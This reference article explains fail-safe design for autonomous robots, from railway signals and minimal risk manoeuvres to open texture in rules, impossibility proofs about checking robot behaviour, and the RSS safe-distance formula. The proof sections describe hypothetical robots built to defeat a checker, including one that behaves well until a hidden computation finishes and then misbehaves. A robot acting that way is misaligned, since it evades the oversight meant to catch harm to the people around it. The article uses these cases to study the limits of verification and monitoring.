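# Fail-safe design for autonomous robots in unstructured environments, and its limits

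## What failing safely means, and why some situations escape any rule

Fail-safe design means building a machine so that, when part of it fails, it ends up in a state that causes no unacceptable harm. Railway signals, lift brakes, truck brakes and the control rods of many nuclear reactors all work this way. Builders of autonomous robots, which sense their surroundings and choose their actions without a person steering them, rely on the same idea. A delivery robot with a dead sensor should stop, and a driverless taxi with a failing computer should pull over. It is much less clear what a robot should do when nothing in it has failed but its instructions do not settle how to handle the situation.

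### A signal that falls to danger

An old railway semaphore signal is a simple example of fail-safe design. It has an arm on a post, which means stop when horizontal and clear when raised. The signaller raises the arm against its own weight by pulling a cable. If the cable snaps, gravity drops the arm to horizontal and the next train stops, even if nobody has noticed the break. Electric signals apply the same principle with a relay, a switch that needs current to stay closed. The green lamp lights only while the relay has power, so a broken wire or a flat battery turns the signal red.

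The designer has picked a harmless state (trains standing still) and arranged for the likely faults to push the machine into it. But a stray live wire can touch the relay's wire and feed it current at the wrong moment, and the signal then shows green with a train in the way. Railway engineers call this a wrong-side failure. They could guard against it only because somebody had thought of stray wires. They use good insulation, and sometimes make the relay depend on two circuits, so that two stray wires would have to touch at once to cause the failure.

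Some machines cannot safely stop when a part fails. An airliner that loses an engine has to keep flying, so its builders give it several engines with separate controls and fuel supplies. Design that keeps a system working after a fault is called fail-operational. Engineers use such terms loosely. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that many papers on automated driving used them without defining them, and proposed classifying a system by how it behaves under a particular combination of faults. They define a safe state as one in which the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk".

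| Label | Does the system still do its job? | Is it in a safe state? |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes, at full performance or better | Yes |
| Fail-degraded | Yes, below full performance | Yes |
| Fail-safe | No, it stops and goes to a defined condition | Yes |
| Fail-unsafe | Perhaps | No |

Their worked example is a car in which two electric motors, A and B, share the steering, with no steering column as backup. Motor A develops a fault and cuts its own torque to zero. Taken alone, motor A has failed safe. If motor B can supply all the torque that the specification requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply less than that but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B cannot supply even that much, A's shutdown leaves a car that nobody can steer. Whether switching a component off is safe therefore depends on what surrounds it. Likewise,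 the semaphore protects trains because drivers have learned to obey it.

### What the classic method takes for granted

Each label in the scheme applies to a combination of faults, and only loosely to a machine. Since faults can occur together, a claim that the whole system is fail-safe has to cover every subset of its possible faults. A machine with n possible faults has 2ⁿ such subsets, so twenty faults give more than a million. Car engineers regularly assume one fault at a time, which leaves all larger combinations outside the claim. Omitting even one combination invalidates the claim for the whole system, and Stolte and colleagues call knowing all the combinations "challenging to say the least".

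That problem is one of bookkeeping, but two further premises of the scheme matter more for robots: that the specification is sufficient, and that a fault-free system can always keep itself in a safe state. Together they imply that a system is safe if nothing in it is broken. This is nearly true of a railway signal, but it is doubtful enough for a car that the industry has two standards. ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 deals with harm from a function that falls short although every component works as designed. The scheme's fault labels are aimed at ISO 26262.

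The method also needs a safe state that the designer knows beforehand and the machine can reach in time. A train on a signalled line has one because people built the line to provide it.

### Places that nobody arranged for the robot

Factories provide safe states in the same way. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a production line where engineers design the robot and workspace together to prevent surprises, and human supervisors handle the rare ones that still occur. Self-driving cars, drones and legged robots lack that help. They work in unstructured environments, which nobody has arranged for the robot and where nobody can list every possible situation in advance.

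Simon Burton, who directed vehicle systems safety at the supplier Bosch, calls such surroundings an "open context" in the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020). He says designers cannot specify them in full because they are too complex and unpredictable, and because they keep changing, so even a complete list would go out of date. He proposes starting with a restricted set of situations that engineers can handle with high confidence and widening it as evidence comes in. Restrictions have drawbacks, though. A car that may drive itself only in good light has to keep measuring the light and hand control to somebody each time it fades, which is itself risky.

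A robot's operating domain is the set of places and conditions in which it is designed to work; car regulators call this the "operational design domain". For a driverless car, it may cover weather, a geographical boundary, hours of the day and types of road. According to *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026), European rules require the car to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the shoulder, when it reaches the edge of its domain, can no longer handle the driving or gets stuck. The manoeuvre must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot finish its trip.

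"Minimal" in "minimal risk condition" means the lowest risk among the options open to the car at that moment, however high that risk is. Stopping in a live motorway lane may be the best option available and still be very dangerous. A draft of ISO 21448 equated the minimal risk condition with a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished the two. Stolte and colleagues also distinguish them, because a stopped car may pose more risk than people accept, and Kröger and Brettin agree. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) goes further and does not count a set manoeuvre as a minimal risk manoeuvre if the car carries it out without examining its surroundings, even if the car stops somewhere harmless. The car's fallback (whatever it does when it should not go on with its task) therefore needs much of the perception and judgement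 that driving needs, whereas the semaphore arm's fallback needed only gravity.

Getting the stopped car moving again is one use of remote assistance, in which people at a distance answer a robot's questions or suggest a course without driving it. Kröger and Brettin report that under German and Swiss rules, a remote operator checks the manoeuvres the car proposes and accepts one or chooses among several. The operator may be supervising other vehicles, may get poor data, and has to go from being nearly idle to making a hard decision within moments. Kröger and Brettin think errors are likely under these conditions, though fewer with experience. They describe the arrangement as handing back to a person a dilemma that a sophisticated machine could not resolve.

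### When every part works

Kröger and Brettin also collected nearly thirty reasons why an automated car might have to stop. Many are familiar faults and hazards, such as a hardware failure, a lost radio link, flash ice or a fog bank. Others concern the edge of the operating domain. They added a group labeled "unexpected, unconsidered by design", which includes hazards that designers could have foreseen but did not consider, hazards they considered but that turn out larger than assumed, and combinations of events beyond anyone's imagination.

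Even a robot in perfect working order can meet an unsettled case, a situation in which its rules give no answer, several answers, or an answer that their makers would reject. Imagine a delivery robot with two orders: stay on the pavement, and give way to wheelchair users. A crew digs up the pavement and lays plywood along the edge of the road for pedestrians. The orders don't settle whether the plywood counts as pavement. Further on, a wheelchair user approaches along a stretch too narrow for both, and the only room to give way is in the roadway, so one order sends the robot off the pavement and the other keeps it on. On the next street, the police have taped off the pavement after an accident. The robot's orders include nothing about tape, so they give the clear answer that it should drive through, which would appal its makers.

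Meanwhile, every sensor reads correctly and every wheel turns. A snapped cable makes the semaphore arm drop by itself, but a gap in the rules doesn't make the robot stop. For that, somebody must first build a detector for gaps, and the detector will need its own rule for what counts as one. This might work with the plywood, because the robot could register that the surface matches nothing it knows. The tape is harder to catch because the robot's orders still return an answer, so nothing sets off an alarm.

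European rules on leaving a minimal risk condition also fit this kind of stop badly. The car may move off once its self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. That works when the cause is a fog bank that lifts, but if the car stopped over whether plywood counts as pavement, the cause remains until a person decides the question.

### Open texture

Better drafting would close many gaps in the rules, but the philosophy of language offers a classic reason to doubt that it would close them all. A 2009 argument about robots rests on that reason, which also bears on later attempts to write traffic rules as formulas.

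Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, proposed the idea in a symposium paper, *Verifiability* (1945, reprinted 1968). He was attacking the view that a statement means no more than the observations that would verify it. Suppose someone says there is a cat next door, and you go and see the animal, stroke it and hear it purr. Then it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't determine whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Waismann's German phrase for this was "porosity of concepts", and a colleague, William Kneale, suggested the English "open texture". *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the object determine whether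 the word applies.

Open texture differs from both ambiguity and ordinary vagueness. An ambiguous word, such as "bank", has two or more established meanings, and the intended one is usually clear from context. A vague word, such as "tall", has borderline cases that everybody can already locate, and anyone who needs a sharp line can draw one; Shapiro and Roberts offer 1.835 metres. Waismann's own contrast was that "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." Rules cannot remedy open texture because nobody knows beforehand where the doubt will arise. Shapiro and Roberts borrow an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The word "mother" was not vague, but once medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it, the question of which was the real mother had no answer. People repaired the language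 afterwards by coining terms such as "gestational mother", but a robot that meets an unforeseen case has to respond before anyone can revise its rules.

Waismann exempted mathematics from open texture. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) explains that the concept of a natural number has a complete definition because a rule of construction generates every instance. Many philosophers would also exempt natural kinds such as gold, because they expect science to discover their boundaries. That exemption helps little with robots, whose instructions are full of words that do not name natural kinds, such as "car", "door", "pavement" and "obstruction". *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* raises a more awkward objection, that Waismann did not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Robot designers should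 also separate them. A better sensor may help a robot that cannot tell whether a shape in the fog is a person, but it will not help one that sees the plywood perfectly and still cannot tell whether a word in its instructions applies to it.

H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, brought the idea of open texture into law. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". Facts do not come already classified, so in the penumbra "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". Three years later, in *The Concept of Law*, Hart called this penumbra open texture and credited Waismann.

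Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, asked about a Second World War military truck set on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, an example that *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) recounts. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller held that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. One need not go that far to see the difficulty, since the truck is clearly a vehicle and applying the rule to it still seems absurd. As with the police tape, the words of the rule give a clear answer that seems wrong.

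Hart and Waismann described slightly different things, and the difference matters for machines. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "open texture" of language*, points out that Waismann wrote about events nobody could have imagined, whereas Hart's lawmakers simply had motor cars in mind and could easily have thought of roller skates. Bix also holds that Hart did not prove from the nature of language that judges must have discretion. Hart at times conceded that judges could apply rules so rigidly that no discretion remained, but argued that this would be a bad idea because the law could no longer adapt to new circumstances. That is a policy argument about how people should apply rules. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, denies that law must have any open texture beyond that of its language. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart and Waismann meant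 different phenomena and that the loose English translation hid the difference.

If Bix is right, a robot's designers face two problems that are easy to confuse. The first is a Hart-style gap, which they can always close by decree. A rule that treats everything with wheels as a vehicle will give an answer for roller skates, prams and wheelchairs. Some of its answers will be foolish, and whether to accept them is a design decision. The second is Waismann's kind of gap, which designers cannot close by decree. Bix imagines a very careful drafter who spends hours listing every object that might count as a vehicle in a park. The cases this drafter still misses begin to resemble Waismann's giant cat.

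### "Keep clear of people"

Almost any mobile robot might be instructed, for example, to keep clear of people. The instruction is easy to apply in the central case, where an adult is walking across the robot's path and the robot must not come close. "Clear" is vague, but the designer can make it precise by setting a minimum distance, such as two metres.

Specifying a distance of two metres doesn't clarify who counts as a person. Does the driver of a parked car count, so that the robot must stay two metres from the car? Does a passenger riding on the robot count? Does a humanoid machine count if someone in another city is steering it, seeing through its cameras and feeling through its hands? Hardly anyone would have thought to ask about such a machine ten years ago, and the ordinary use of the word "person" doesn't settle how the robot should treat it.

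Other cases resemble Fuller's truck. If a man has collapsed and the robot is carrying the defibrillator, he is clearly a person, but keeping two metres away from him is wrong. In a crowded corridor, no position satisfies the rule, because people walk up to the robot from both sides. Stopping, the usual fallback, does not keep the robot clear of people who keep coming, and if the corridor is the way out of a burning building, a stopped robot obstructs the exit.

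## The 2009 argument that no fail-safe mechanism can settle every case

Waismann and Hart wrote about words and laws. In Taiwan, Yueh-Hsuan Weng, a former government official, and Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun of National Chiao Tung University extended the idea to robots. Japan and South Korea were then preparing for people and robots to live side by side by 2030, and the three researchers wanted safety law to be ready. In *Toward the Human-Robot Co-Existence Society* (2009), they argued that no safeguard built into a robot could deal with everything the robot would meet in such a society.

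### From the factory fence to the nursing home

Their argument starts with industrial robots. *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws* (2009), a PhysOrg feature on the paper, describes the death of Kenji Urada, who entered a restricted zone at a Kawasaki plant in 1981 to work on a robot. He had not switched it off completely, and its hydraulic arm pushed him into the machinery next to it. The hazard was a strong arm moving in a known space while a person was there. Engineers can list the hazards of such a machine and guard against each one with, for example, a fence, a stop button, or a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the gate. Cutting the power is safe because nobody needs the arm to keep moving.

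Robots that work in nursing homes and offices pose these machine hazards too, and Weng and colleagues add "open texture risk", the risk from unpredictable interactions in unstructured environments. Natural language is the standard example, since a robot may interpret a word in a way nobody intended and act on it. Weng, Chen and Sun had warned in *The Legal Crisis of Next Generation Robots* (2007) that regulations for industrial robots would stop working as robots became more autonomous.

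Weng and colleagues conclude that a fail-safe mechanism that solves all open-texture problems is "virtually impossible". Even if designers fit a safeguard against every hazard they have listed, open texture produces others. Rules on design, testing and approval, which apply before any harm occurs, will therefore not prevent every accident. Weng and colleagues want regulators to combine this pre-safety regulation with post-safety regulation, which covers liability, recalls and compensation. To make it easier to divide responsibility after an accident, they also propose a new legal category, "third existence", for machines that look and behave like living things but are not self-aware. The law at the time treated robots as ordinary property.

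Roboticists still distinguish hazards they can list from those they can't. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, the researcher Robey recalls that shutting a robot down at preset limits was often enough, because designers could anticipate most risks. Robey thinks robots that respond to many kinds of input in real time need several layers of protection.

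### Replacing Asimov's laws with reflexes

In 2009 the best-known proposal for safe robots was still Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his science fiction of the 1940s. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

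Weng and Chen explained their objections to Asimov's laws in the PhysOrg feature. Asimov wrote the laws in ordinary human language, which was easy in fiction, but a real robot would have to work out what "injure" and "harm" cover, and such words carry open texture risk. Chen added that this ambiguity leaves the responsibilities of developers, owners and governments unclear. The laws also make safety depend entirely on the robot's own intelligence. Chen preferred to base safety on a combination of safeguards inside the robot, how people and robots interact, and legal control over how people use robots and what code the robots run.

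Weng, Chen and Sun call the safeguards inside the robot Safety Intelligence. In *Safety Intelligence and Legal Machine Language* (2008), they proposed building these safeguards with a Legal Machine Language, which would use non-verbal information from the robot's sensors and actuators instead of sentences. Roboticists would design something like a nervous reflex, and legal scholars would define its safety content. Just as a person pulls their hand off a hot pan before thinking about it, a gripper might open whenever the force on it passed a limit, without the robot having to reason about whether the person in its grip was suffering "harm".

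Weng had another reason for keeping robots away from legal language. If a robot could interpret human law exactly, people would have to ask whether it should have legal status and rights, and whether there should be robot lawyers and judges. The group also leaned towards prohibiting robots with "human-based intelligence", meaning the capacity for abstract thought.

A reflex avoids some interpretation at the moment of action only because people did the interpreting beforehand. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured how much difference that earlier interpretation makes. They simulated a robot arm that pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 cm wide, with the centre cell normally off limits. They wrote the rules in a logic that lets one rule override another, and had the planning software discard any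 push it predicted would break them. In 400 runs, the cube stayed wholly out of the forbidden cell 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as without the rules.

Perception errors caused part of the shortfall. The software had to estimate the cube's position from a camera image, and when the estimate was wrong, it applied the logic correctly to the wrong position. Adding a safety margin of about 4 cm to allow for such errors raised compliance to 88.7%. The phrase "in the cell" was also ambiguous. The cube might count as in the cell when its centre is inside or when any part of it is, and the planner might check this at intervals or along the whole path. All of these are faithful translations of the rule, but compliance differed drastically between them, even in a world that the researchers had built themselves and that contained only one cube.

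Encoding rules can still be useful. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which is about software for lawyers, accepts that an open-textured legal argument may have no uniquely correct formalisation. It still finds formal methods useful for deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules, and for checking that an argument covers every required factor in the right order. A limit on a robot's speed or grip force resembles a deadline, but a Legal Machine Language would cover a duty not to harm people only as far as somebody had broken that duty down into such limits.

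### The coin on the lunch counter

J. Storrs Hall responded to the 2009 paper in the Foresight Institute's *Robo-ethics paper and Open-Texture Risk*. Hall, who had already written about the problem in *Beyond AI*, called it "formalist float" and illustrated it with an example set at a lunch counter. A man finishes his coffee, leaves a dime by his cup as a tip for the waitress, pays at the till and goes. Another customer then slides the dime to his own place with a fingertip, pays and goes too.

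It is hard to say what the customer stole. The waitress still gets the dime that the owner meant her to have, the customer never picked it up, and no law required him to leave his own tip. Yet almost everybody will feel that he stole something. A robot with a formal definition of theft would find no theft here and, as with the police tape across the pavement, nothing in its rules would mark the case as doubtful.

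Hall concluded that any formal system needs some common-sense way to fill the gaps between its rules, and added that this is the hard problem of AI itself, not just of robot ethics. The Taiwanese group wanted to keep robots simple and at a distance from human meanings, whereas Hall's remedy requires a robot that understands why moving the dime was wrong. Hall also wanted systems to be as simple as possible, and worried more about whether they would work as intended than about their ethics. But a simple housecleaning robot that finds a coin on a table has no way to work out whose it is or what it is for.

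### A robot that contradicts its checker

Even if every possible action were plainly legal or plainly illegal, no general method could always tell whether a given robot will keep to the rules. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) prove this in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, a technical report from Utrecht University.

In the 2009 model, every robot repeats a cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and an observer has full access to its program and data. The observer gives this information about two interacting robots to a checker, which outputs "yes" if what one does to the other will be acceptable and "no" if it won't. The checker must always be right, for every robot that anybody could program, and may not output "I don't know". The robots can read each other's programs and run the checker themselves. The rule for what is acceptable must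 also be "non-trivial", meaning that in at least one recognised situation, a robot can choose between a message that the observer finds acceptable and one that the observer doesn't. For instance, one robot may advise another, which faces a dilemma, to go left or right, when the observer considers only "left" ethical.

Someone could program a contrarian robot. Before it sends its advice, it uses the checker to predict whether a robot of the same make as the one in front of it would give acceptable advice in its place. If the checker outputs "yes", the contrarian sends the unacceptable message, and if "no", the acceptable one. When a contrarian meets another contrarian, the checker predicts the message the first robot is about to send, and it then makes that prediction false by sending the other message. So no checker can be right about every robot.

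The proof assumes nothing about how the checker works inside, so a cleverer checker would not help. It also holds for robots with limited memory, as long as the checker is efficient enough to run on such a robot. For robots with unlimited memory, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann give another proof, based on Alan Turing's halting problem. They describe a robot that behaves well while it runs a long computation in the background, a hundred steps at a time, and starts to misbehave if the computation ever finishes. To determine whether this robot always behaves well, the checker would have to determine whether the computation finishes, and no algorithm can do that for all computations.

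Observing the robot cannot settle every case either. In *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) considered a tester who has the program, chooses what the robot encounters, and gives a verdict after a finite time. They proved that any such tester would misjudge some robot, since a robot's misbehaviour can depend on what happens after the test.

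These results depend on how the model represents a robot. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) built a different formalism in reply to a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. Fox found that the theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained, so checking for such traits is not necessarily impossible. The Utrecht proofs do not simply apply Rice's theorem to robots, but they do need the assumptions that make the contrarian or the time-delayed robot a legitimate program.

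### What the impossibility result leaves possible

The contrarian robot's program contains both messages, labelled correctly, and is written to send the wrong one, so open texture doesn't cause the error. The Utrecht result therefore establishes a separate limit and doesn't prove the 2009 claim. This limit would remain even if the rules had no gaps, but it still leaves many cases that a fail-safe mechanism could settle.

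The 2009 argument concerns a checker for all robots, but an engineer who wants to certify one delivery robot can study that robot and write its program to be easy to study. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann themselves suggest restricting the programs people may use, and their later report favours "correctness-by-construction", in which designers build the proof along with the program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, make the same case for AI systems in general. They would assemble a system from operations already proved sound and require it always to reach an end state in a finite number of steps.

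Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this helps less than it seems to. For a fixed, finite system the question has a computable answer, but the computation may take far too long. If the system then modifies itself, a certificate for the old version doesn't carry over to the new one. Gumbau Mezquita is concerned with machines of general intelligence that rewrite themselves. A delivery robot doesn't do that, but its manufacturer sends it software updates, and a proof about the original program doesn't automatically cover the updated one.

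Proofs about particular robots have another weakness, which comes from open texture. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, point out that verifying a system that acts in the real world requires a model of its surroundings, and that this model is necessarily incomplete. It may not include plywood laid along the edge of a road, for example. The verification is correct as long as the real surroundings match the model.

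The result also does not rule out cautious monitors. A runtime monitor checks the robot's behaviour while it runs and can trigger a fallback. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude that no general "ethical governor" can exist, which is true of a governor that has to predict what a program will do. The contrarian defeats the checker because it acts after the checker has produced its output. A monitor placed between the program and the motors receives the finished command and can block it, and the program cannot change that command in response. Such a monitor may also block a command when it cannot tell whether the command is acceptable, an option the theorem does not allow its checker. It will then sometimes stop a robot that was about to do nothing wrong, and whether that matters depends on what happens when the robot stops.

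### Settling a question and staying safe

The 2009 claim is that no fail-safe mechanism can solve every open-texture problem. This is very plausible, though it rests on the nature of language and unstructured environments rather than on a theorem. It does not imply that a robot must become dangerous whenever a problem stays unsolved.

When the semaphore signal's cable snaps, nothing has determined whether the line ahead is clear, but standing still is acceptable either way. The same reasoning works for doubts about words. Suppose a rule has k possible readings, which allow the sets of actions A₁, …, Aₖ. Settling the case requires finding out which reading is right, but staying safe only requires an action that every reading allows, which is any action in A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ. The delivery robot that cannot tell whether plywood counts as pavement can wait on the old pavement for a moment, since waiting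 there doesn't break its orders under either reading.

This approach also works for the cube on the grid. If the planner keeps every part of the cube out of the centre cell along its whole path, it satisfies every reading of "in the cell" without anyone having to choose between them. This leaves little room to move, because a 9 cm cube in a 13.3 cm cell has only about 4 cm to spare. A larger cube, or a few more cautious readings, might leave no possible path.

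The regulatory half of the 2009 argument holds despite this criticism. Some unsettled cases will end in harm, wherever no fallback is available or the robot fails to use it, and that is enough to justify liability and recalls alongside design rules.

When would a fallback be enough? The four conditions below are this reference's own analysis, and none of the authors named above states them as a set. A fallback keeps a robot safe in an unsettled case only if:

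1. the robot notices that the case is unsettled;
2. at least one action open to it is acceptable on every reading of its rules;
3. the robot can identify that action and carry it out with what it knows at the time;
4. the action stays acceptable if it lasts, or if many robots take it at once.

Trouble is easiest to detect when rules conflict. In the simulation by Waldner and colleagues, a red sign obliges the arm to put the cube in the centre cell, while a standing rule keeps the cube out. The logic detects the conflict, and a further rule then stops the arm. Police tape and the sliding dime produce no such conflict. A monitor might compare the surroundings with the model that the designers used in their proofs and raise an alarm at a mismatch, but it can only compare features that somebody thought to measure. Designers can partly avoid the need for detection by making a precaution permanent,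 like the 4 cm margin kept around the cube on every push. But a permanent precaution also hampers the robot in ordinary conditions, which limits how large the precaution can be.

Whether an acceptable action exists depends on the rules and on the place. The 2022 Utrecht proof has to treat rules that an idle robot satisfies separately from rules that an idle robot breaks. An idle robot normally satisfies a rule against running into people, and a robot with only rules of this kind can always fall back on standing still. But a robot standing idle in a fire exit breaks a rule to keep the exit clear. If a robot is subject to both rules, every available action may sometimes break one of them, and better software will not create an acceptable action. The designers may still be able to avoid the situation, for instance by keeping the robot out of narrow exits.

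Even when an acceptable action exists, the robot may also be unable to use it. In Waldner and colleagues' system, the planner may predict that a push will leave the cube in a permitted cell when the actual push sends it into the forbidden one. After a violation, the arm is supposed to move the cube to the nearest permitted cell. To apply this rule, the software must first detect that the cube is in the wrong place, using the same camera estimate that may have caused the mistake. A fallback is more dependable when it needs less information than the task it interrupts, as waiting on the pavement does.

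An action that is acceptable at first can become unacceptable if it lasts too long or if many robots take it at once. A delivery robot that waits beside the plywood for a minute is in nobody's way. After an hour it may be blocking wheelchair users it should give way to, and its battery may be running too low for it to move aside. Robots of the same make run the same program, so roadworks that stop one will stop the next, and by lunchtime there may be a dozen at the same kerb. Each is doing what its designers tested and approved for a single robot. To find out whether the pavement is still passable, the designers would have to test the whole group for as long as it takes a person to come and move the robots or tell them to go on.

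## Turning traffic rules into formulas

Makers of automated cars have to decide what the rules their cars must follow mean before the cars drive. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in their lane, requires such a car to obey the traffic rules of whatever country it is in and adds requirements of its own. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) notes that some of these added requirements are specific, such as the permitted following distance, so a tester can mark each run as a pass or a fail. Others are general, such as the requirement that the car not cause a reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and the manufacturer has to argue with evidence that the car will meet them. Engineers have tried to turn as much of this general language as they can into formulas that a computer can check.

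### A formula for a safe distance

Every driver knows the rule "keep a safe distance from the car in front", but the word "safe" is vague. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a formula for this distance as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology.

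"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that a model is needed because test drives could never prove a car safe. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. If the public expects machines to be a thousand times safer, testers would need a billion hours of driving, or roughly 30 billion miles, to show it. They would have to start again after changing one line of the planning software.

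With RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aimed for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. RSS does not guarantee that the car will never crash, because a car with others on every side cannot stop one of them from hitting it, and the only sure way to avoid that situation is to stay off the road. The researchers describe RSS as one interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others.

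For two cars in one lane, they imagine a bad case. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, speeds up during that moment, and then brakes less hard than the car in front. The distance is safe if the rear car still stops in time. This gives a minimum distance of

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
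- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- a is the most that the rear car will accelerate during the response time;
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will then apply;
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term, the front car's braking distance, is subtracted because the front car keeps moving while it slows. If the total is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

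Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes, while the front car needs 25 m to stop. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55 m, so the safe distance is about 40 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs about 37 m, and the safe distance falls to 22 m. German drivers use half the speedometer reading in metres as a rule of thumb, which gives 36 m.

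| Rear car brakes at least (m/s²) | Front car brakes at most (m/s²) | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 40 m |
| 6 | 8 | 22 m |
| 4 | 10 | 45 m |
| 6 | 10 | 27 m |
| 4 | no limit | 65 m |

The formula replaces the word "safe" with parameters, so its answer is only as reliable as their values. A 22 m gap is guaranteed to be enough only if the rear car can always brake at 6 m/s² or more and the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m instead of 25 m. The rear car then has 42 m to stop, including the gap, but needs 47 m in the worst case, so it hits the front car.

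Whenever the distance falls below *d*, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, as long as the assumptions hold, a car that always does this never runs into the car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for motion along the lane in a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

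The need for a proof also influenced which duties RSS contains. RSS does not require a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. Such a rule might be sensible, but a car between two others could then have to accelerate for the one behind and brake for the one in front. Without that duty, a car can work out a limit on its acceleration for each nearby car separately and obey the strictest.

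Even for two cars in one lane, the rule that whoever hits a car from behind is at fault gives the wrong answer if the front car rolls backwards down a hill or reverses quickly into a parking space. Someone had thought of these cases, so RSS could include a separate definition for cars moving towards each other.

### Who chooses the numbers

A higher b_max protects the rear car against more of what the front car might do, but makes the rear car drive more cautiously. With no limit on b_max, the rear car has to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic cannot flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, perhaps with different ones for robots and humans, or for dry roads and ice. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) explains that measurement alone cannot determine these values, because RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive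 driving, and the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts.

Regulators had set very few such numbers by 2022. An overview by IEEE (2022), an engineering association that publishes technical standards, listed only two. German rules let an automated car assume that the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s², and UN Regulation 157 treats any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. With 10 as b_max and 5 as b_min, the formula gives 34 m, very close to the German rule of thumb. The match is partly luck, because the UN figure was not intended as b_min, and a response time of one second instead of half a second would raise the result to 49 m.

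The overview introduced IEEE 2846, a standard on what an automated car should assume about other road users. According to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Jack Weast, an engineer at Intel, led the working group, and Intel, then Mobileye's owner, offered RSS as a starting point. For common situations, such as following a vehicle or approaching a junction with a blocked view, the standard lists the assumptions that a safety model must include. For example, a car following another must assume an upper limit on how hard the car ahead will brake, but the standard gives this limit only as a symbol, and someone else has to supply the number.

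IEEE 2846 calls for assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". It doesn't fix how high a rate must be to count as credible. Its list of situations is not exhaustive, and it sets no pass or fail criteria. According to the IEEE working group's web page (*WG*), the standard also leaves out errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee that a car is safe. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. The working group has since published advice on finding suitable values, IEEE 3321-2024, but following it does not guarantee safety either.

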